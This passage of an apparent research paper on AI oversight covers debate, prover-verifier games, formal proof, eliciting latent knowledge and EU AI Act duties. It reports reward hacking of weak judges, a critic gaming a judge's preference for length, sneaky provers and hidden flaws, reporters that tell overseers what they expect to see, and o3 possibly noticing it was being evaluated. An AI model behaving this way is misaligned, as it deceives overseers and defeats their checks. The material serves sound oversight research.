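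Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but three other commercial models showed no significant change, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that might be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given the profiles of particular people reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

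Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a reason for such mixed results. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the other two pairings, the judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken.

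Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test on problems with known answers before anyone relies on a debate. One critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Debate can also be part of training. When a model learns from a weaker judge's scores, it often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using a weaker judge's scores. Without a critic, the model's scores kept rising while its real accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%.

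In early trials, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A 150-word limit solved this, but Kenton and colleagues warn that it can also stop a critic from saying enough. That is a serious drawback in a complexity case, where the flaw may take many words to explain.

A dishonest debater can also hide a flaw in an argument too complicated for the judge to assess. Theorists call this the obfuscated-arguments problem and have proposed a more elaborate form of debate to reduce it. Elasky and colleagues also cite a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate did best, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

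### Complexity: solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Overseers can also ask for work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions so strange that people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly.

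Their remedy was a game with repeated rounds. A small model, the verifier, first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, then practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions as well, so it becomes harder to fool. The ideal result has two properties:

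- completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, and the verifier accepts them
- soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can write

Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though it was trained with the small verifier and not with people. The final solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as 60% and 80%.

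Kim and Lee try to avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

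The gap between prover and verifier matters. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training, but training became unstable with a ten-thousandth. They suspect that a verifier can be too weak, but don't rule out poor settings as the cause. Their method also needs problems with known answers, which limits its use for overseers whose hardest cases have no known answers.

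Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, but a faithful explanation must also match how the model reached that answer. Debate and prover-verifier training help an overseer decide whether an output is correct, but they don't reveal whether the model would behave differently after some rare trigger.

### Complexity: formal proof

The strictest check is a formal proof, in which a computer verifies every step. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) gives the example of a function that must find the number that appears only once in a list, such as 7 in the list 4, 7, 4. People specify which lists the function can receive and what it must return, using an unambiguous language such as Lean. The proof then shows that the function meets this specification for every such list.

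Length hardly matters here, because nobody has to read the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing suits language models well because a small, verified program will reject any invalid proof, and they then have to try again. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), some cryptographic software, operating-system kernels and compilers already come with proofs, but such proofs remain rare in everyday software.

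The weak point is the specification. If it requires only that a sorting program return numbers in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. People or models can also make errors when they translate ordinary language into formal language. According to the title of a paper by Hansen, cited in *ProofStudio* (2026), checking an AI's formal version of a proof in Lean does not guarantee that the ordinary-language proof is correct.

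Formal proof therefore helps most when people can specify exactly what they want, as they often can for code that a model has written. Nobody can write such a specification for good medical advice. Proofs about the inner workings of large networks are also not yet feasible, because even compact proofs lose too much accuracy as networks grow.

### Alien concepts: training overseers

Dividing the work does not help if every part depends on the unknown concept. Someone who doesn't know the offside rule won't understand the assistant referee's flag any better by watching the match in one-minute clips. Debate has a similar problem, because a judge who lacks the concept can only take a critic's word that an answer misuses it.

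The worst result in Xu and colleagues' study may be an example. Splitting up graduate-level science questions reduced accuracy by 41.7 points. The participants were not experts, and many parts of a chemistry question still require knowledge of chemistry. Hiring chemists would probably have helped, but when only a model has a concept, overseers have to train an expert because there are none to hire.

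People can sometimes learn a machine's idea from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's. An overseer must also notice when the machine is wrong, which is harder. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

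A course for overseers should include many of the model's mistakes, and the final examination should report a separate score for how well trainees catch them. If the model is right in 90% of the test cases, a trainee who approves everything will score 90% without catching any errors.

Reading debates is unlikely to replace such a course. After a debate, Carro and colleagues asked some judges a different question on the same topic. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

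Trained overseers also need a shared glossary, or each will develop their own version of the concept. An entry should give the word, several clear examples, some near misses, and the model version it describes. Overseers who have studied the entry should agree on new cases. Their shared answers should also match the facts wherever those can be checked, because overseers may agree only because they all learned the same mistake.

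Overseers will need to check the glossary regularly. During training, o3 changed how it used words such as "watchers", so an entry that was accurate for one version may mislead people about the next. A word that makes a model behave in a certain way may be useless for recognising that behaviour, so overseers need to test each entry for both uses.

### Alien concepts: translating what the model knows

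If people can't learn the concept, the model might still be able to report its conclusions in human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes why this is difficult. Its example is a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may contain information that the cameras will be wrong, but the predicted picture looks fine to anyone who sees it.

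People would like to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the model's internal state. Training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model represents as true, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras work and everyone is safe | "Everyone is safe" | "Everyone is safe" |
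| The cameras work and someone is hurt | "Someone is hurt" | "Someone is hurt" |
| Somebody has tampered with the cameras and someone is hurt | "Someone is hurt" | "Everyone is safe" |

If people can supply correct answers only for the first two situations, both reporters will score perfectly in training. The human simulator may also be easier to learn. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. A human simulator avoids that difficulty because it needs to know only how people think.

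Obvious remedies tend to have loopholes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change with the model's internal state, since a human simulator might ignore that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the camera picture. Its answers would then change with the state without translating it.

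Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a variable latent for people if people can't observe it directly. In one example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that record temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine. People have no direct way to mark its answers about sunshine, though they can mark those about wind.

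The theorem shows that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict can give the same answers throughout training and receive the same rewards, so a method based only on those answers cannot distinguish between them.

The theorem rules out certainty, but training might still produce honest systems most of the time. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internals. People can sometimes make a latent variable observable. For example, astronomers first inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope. Similarly, an overseer worried about tampering may do better to install a second camera than to build a translator.

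Another of Friedl and colleagues' examples is closer to an alien concept. A drone navigates with a laser sensor and sends all the raw measurements to its operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but, unlike the drone, can't interpret them, so another sensor of the same kind would not help.

### Current experiments on translation

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's stated probability for an event with a belief inferred from many of its other answers and decisions. For the best models, the stated probability accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's power to predict the model's other responses, but it was much less informative for weak models.

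This result is good news for anyone who wants to ask a capable model a direct question. But it can't show which kind of reporter the model is, because both measures come from the model's outputs and a human simulator could be just as consistent.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. Users would then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model will extend the trend beyond the best evaluator used in training. It could instead learn only to imitate the best one, so the method needs to be tested on questions that the best training evaluator gets wrong.

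A third approach is to examine the model's internals. *MechELK* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to search for knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. One of its test sets has 1,200 factual questions and models trained to answer them incorrectly while retaining the correct answers. Because researchers know the correct answers, they can score what the method recovers. However, these tests concern hidden facts that people already have the concepts to state. A method could pass them and still be unable to express a concept that human language lacks.

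Overseers could test a reporter by staging situations that would normally fool them. In the camera example, one team would tamper with some cameras and record the truth with hidden ones, and another team would question the reporter. A direct translator would report the tampering, but a human simulator would not. The developers must keep these cases out of training, or the reporter could learn to recognise only staged tampering. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about the kinds of deception that people can stage.

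### Missing explanations: funding and access

If a behaviour probably has a short explanation in familiar terms, the remedy is research, which may require access to the model as well as money. An outsider could trace much of DeepSeek-R1's gibberish to a faulty server because the model is open, but o3's use of "illusions" and "overshadows" is much harder to investigate from outside OpenAI.

Investigators of a closed model would need the full reasoning text, the settings that produced it and a way to change the model's activations. Versions saved during training would also help them track how the meanings of odd words change. Developers have good reasons not to publish all this, including the risk that competitors copy the model. They could instead let outside investigators work on the company's computers and guarantee their right to publish what they find.

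Funders should pay for failed searches as well as successful ones, provided that the team has first measured its success rate on known explanations.

### Missing explanations: a public register

Developers already publish some unexplained findings, but they scatter them through long documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, mentions the non-Latin script in the model's reasoning. A public register would put such findings in one place and in a standard form. The first three rows of the proposed entry below use what the system card reports.

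| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Words in non-Latin script appear in English reasoning text |
| Size | 0.55% of reasoning tokens, about 34 times GPT-5's rate |
| What is known | The words often make sense in context and are more common in repetitive loops |
| What is unknown | Whether the words affect the model's answers |
| Next test | Translate only those words and measure the change in accuracy |
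| Limit on use until then | Monitors must be able to read every language that appears |
| Retest | After six months or when a new version appears, whichever comes first |

Each entry should also name the exact model version and computer set-up, since either may cause the behaviour. Independent researchers should be able to add entries, because a developer might prefer to leave out an embarrassing one.

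A register would also show how often researchers fail to explain a behaviour, which can't be learned from published successes alone. If developers and researchers registered behaviours before anyone tried to explain them, they could later count how many had received a short explanation, how many had needed a new concept and how many remained unexplained.

If a certain phrase makes a model ignore its safety rules and no one has yet explained why, attackers could learn how to use the phrase from a public entry. Whoever runs the register could keep such entries private for a fixed period, as software companies often do with security flaws.

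### Missing explanations: limits and a date

While research continues, overseers should fit limits on use to the specific gap in understanding, because a general warning to "use with caution" gives staff nothing specific to do. For example, part of the race signal in X-rays comes from how hospitals take and process the images, so a hospital that uses an X-ray model for diagnosis could restrict the model to X-ray machines it has been tested on and compare its error rates across groups of patients.

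Every limit also needs a retest date. Without one, a temporary restriction may become permanent, or staff may quietly stop applying it. A retest should use a better tool if one exists. In the earlier example, one failed search with a tool that succeeds 70% of the time lowered the chance of a familiar explanation from 33% to 13%. Three independent failures with a tool that succeeds 20% of the time would lower it only to 20%, and repeated searches with the same tool are rarely independent.

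If good tools keep failing, overseers should reconsider the verdict, because each case calls for a different remedy and the wrong one wastes effort.

| Verdict | Remedy | Remedy that would be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity case | Split the work and make someone responsible for the whole; use debate, solutions that weaker checkers can follow, or formal proof | Lessons or a new word meant to fit the whole behaviour into one person's head |
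| Alien-concept case | Train overseers, keep a shared glossary, and test translations on cases that would fool people | Splitting the work among people who all lack the concept |
| Missing-explanation case | Fund research and give investigators access; register the behaviour, limit its use and set a date for retesting | A permanent system of debates or specially trained overseers for something that a page of ordinary language could explain |

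## What should overseers do when the verdict is uncertain?

Acting on the most probable verdict isn't always best, because some mistakes are far worse than others. With three cases, there are six ways to mistake one for another.

### Six possible mistakes

| What the behaviour really is | What overseers think it is | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missing explanation | Complexity | Research stops too early, and elaborate checking continues indefinitely |
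| Missing explanation | Alien concept | Overseers take a long course to learn something they could have read in a few minutes |
| Complexity | Missing explanation | Decisions wait for an explanation that will not come |
| Complexity | Alien concept | Overseers learn a word that fits some of the behaviour and trust it for the rest |
| Alien concept | Complexity | Checkers approve parts that they cannot judge |
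| Alien concept | Missing explanation | Researchers search only among familiar concepts, or settle for one that fits roughly |

If overseers wrongly decide that a behaviour is too complex, the mistake tends to last, because nobody then looks for the short explanation that would correct it. If researchers had stopped when the networks that multiply numbers seemed to need every frequency, they would never have tried listing the numbers in a different order.

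Waiting for an explanation that doesn't exist is easier to notice, because deadlines pass without one. But researchers can always say their tools are inadequate and ask for another year. Meanwhile, a useful system may go unused, or a risky one may stay in use under limits that overseers meant to last six months.

Mistaking an unfamiliar concept for complexity is probably the most dangerous error, because the checking looks thorough. If ten people each approve one part of a decision, but none of them knows the concept the decision depends on, their approvals are little evidence that it is right.

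### A decision with invented costs

Suppose a company's researchers arrive at the probabilities from the earlier worked example: 8% for complexity, 53% for an alien concept and 39% for a missing explanation. The obvious choice is to train overseers. The costs below are invented. They are in thousands of euros and include the damage from errors that overseers miss.

| Action | Cost if complexity | Cost if alien concept | Cost if missing explanation | Average cost |
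|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train overseers now | 900 | 300 | 300 | 348 |
| Split the checking | 200 | 900 | 300 | 610 |
| Search for an explanation first, and train overseers if the search fails | 950 | 350 | 140 | 316 |

The average weights each cost by its probability. The search costs 50, including the income the company loses by limiting use of the model while it waits. If a short, familiar explanation exists, the team has a 70% chance of finding it. If the team finds it, the company needs no special training, so the cost in that column is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 350 = 140.

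Searching first is cheapest on average, although an alien concept is the most probable verdict. In this example, a search is worth paying for if

chance that a familiar explanation exists × chance of finding it × saving > cost of the search

Here the left-hand side is 0.39 × 0.7 × 300, or about 82, which is more than 50. With a tool that succeeds only 20% of the time, the left-hand side would be about 23, and the company should start training at once. It should also start training if one search with the 70% tool has failed, because the chance of a familiar explanation is then about 16%, and even an independent second search with the same success rate would save only about 34 on average.

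A small chance of a disaster can change which action is best. If trained overseers would miss errors costing 10,000 in the complexity case, instead of 900 in total, the average cost of training rises to 1,076 and that of searching first to 1,044. Splitting the checking still costs 610, so it is now the best action, even though it is the remedy for the least probable verdict. Overseers' cost estimates will be rough, so they should vary them and see whether the best action changes.

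### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

All three actions assume that the company may use the model before anyone can explain it. Doctors have done the same with some drugs, relying on evidence that patients got better. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain.

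*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the corresponding position on AI the "Validation View". On this view, the more accurate and reliable a tool proves to be, the less it needs to be explained. The opposing "Explanation View" gives explanations more weight.

Supporters of validation can also point to treatments that harmed patients despite having convincing explanations behind them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

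For this kind of testing, developers would have to name the exact task, try the system on data from several places, and find the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. They would then compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures patients' health, and keep checking its results after hospitals adopt it.

But a trial provides evidence only about conditions like those in the trial, so no number of tests can limit the error rate for kinds of cases the testers left out. If a system makes no serious error in n independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors on similar cases is below about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a serious error support a limit of one in 1,000, and a limit of one in a million would take about three million tests.

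Unlike aspirin, a capable AI system may respond to signs that it is being tested. During training, o3 increasingly wrote about "watchers" and others who might be grading its work. This doesn't prove that o3 behaved worse when it expected no checks, but it is a reason not to assume that test results will hold outside tests.

Restricting a system to the conditions it was tested in answers much of this objection for a narrow task, such as reading one type of eye scan. This helps much less with a general assistant that both writes code and gives medical advice, because nobody can list all its uses in advance and test them.

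### The case for models that people can understand

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should build understandable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She thinks this often requires no loss of accuracy, especially when the data are tables of meaningful variables.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is about as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Such mistakes have sometimes affected bail decisions.

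Understanding can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

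She also objects to explanations that only approximate a model. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and it may rely on different information even when it agrees. For example, criminal history and age correlate with race in US data, so an approximation could predict a model's answers from race even if the model never uses race. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still help doctors understand what a system does, justify their decisions and work with it more accurately. An approximation may be useful for these purposes without being a faithful explanation.

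The best reply to Rudin is that understandable models are not always good enough. Her strongest evidence concerns tabular data, and nobody has yet built a fully understandable language model that performs nearly as well as the leading opaque ones. If an opaque model finds cancers that an understandable one misses, refusing to use the opaque model also harms patients. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes field might need a black box, though she had not come across such a field. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) allows black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if "absolutely necessary", and says it is doubtful that they ever are.

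A trial should measure how often the doctor and model together are right, because patients depend on both and comparing the models alone can mislead. Suppose an opaque model is right 92% of the time and an understandable one 90%. If doctors can see the understandable model's reasoning and catch half of its mistakes, together they are right 95% of the time. If doctors catch only a tenth of the opaque model's mistakes, together they are right 92.8% of the time. These figures are invented and ignore correct answers that doctors wrongly overrule.

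A well-known pneumonia model predicted that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. Those who favour validation can reply that the fault would lie in using the data for the wrong decision. Even so, understanding the model exposes the danger before anyone is hurt, while a trial might expose it only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

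Under any verdict, a sensible first step is therefore to follow Rudin's advice and try to build an understandable model for the task. If it performs about as well as the opaque model, there is little reason to use the opaque one, whatever makes it opaque. If the opaque model is clearly better, using it is easiest to defend when the task is narrow, the test cases resemble real ones, and people can discover and correct mistakes quickly. Good test scores are not enough to justify using a system that can take irreversible actions in untested situations.

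### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems without requiring models that people can fully understand. Article 13, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, says a system must be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's tested accuracy and list known circumstances that could affect it. A description of the system's ability to help explain its output is required only "where applicable".

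According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much. They must also be able to overrule the system or stop it safely. Overseers can do much of this without a faithful explanation of how the system works.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Having a second person check protects well against carelessness, but not against a mistake that neither person has the concept to recognise.

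These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

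The Regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems as of October 2026, the one on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates will not move automatically if the other standards are late.

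Recent guidance does little to settle how much overseers must understand. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are non-binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk, leaving the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk category. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* concern Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people they are dealing with an AI.

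It is also still hard to say when oversight is good enough, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in some automated decisions, but in less specific terms.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 distinguishes between complexity, unfamiliar concepts and missing explanations. The overview on the European Commission's *AI Act* page also treats opacity as a single problem, saying that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision. *The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* separates complexity from secrecy and from users' lack of technical knowledge, but it does not divide complexity further. This distinction is the paper's analysis, not a legal rule.

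Article 14 could still matter when an explanation is missing, because overseers must be able to interpret output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". If a new tool explains a behaviour that older ones could not, a regulator could reasonably expect overseers to use it.

### Measures that suit every verdict

Some precautions are worth taking before anyone knows which case applies. The first is to compare the system's answers with what actually happened and with the results of the best alternative. A random sample of ordinary cases can be used to estimate the overall error rate. Testers should also add unusual cases, because a system that relies on one hidden cue may fail whenever that cue is misleading. For example, testing a classifier on pictures of wolves on grass could reveal that it identifies wolves by the snow behind them.

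Overseers should also introduce the system in a way they can reverse. They can first run it alongside the existing procedure without acting on its answers, then let it handle a small share of cases. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions a day and takes a week to notice a fault. The fault could affect up to 70,000 decisions if the system handles every case, but only up to 700 if it handles 1% of them.

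A stop button is useful only if the organisation can manage without the system. A hospital that switches off its X-ray model still needs enough doctors who can read X-rays, so it should keep them in practice. Stopping the system can't undo some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Overseers can require a person's approval for those actions even if the system works alone on everything else.

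Finally, overseers should retest the system on a fixed date, and sooner if the model, its users or its inputs change. The law firm Steptoe reports that providers of high-risk systems in the EU must still have a plan for monitoring them after sale, and that the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. The retest date could go in that plan. The retest should use new cases that the developer has not seen, and overseers should decide beforehand what error rate would make them restrict or withdraw the system.
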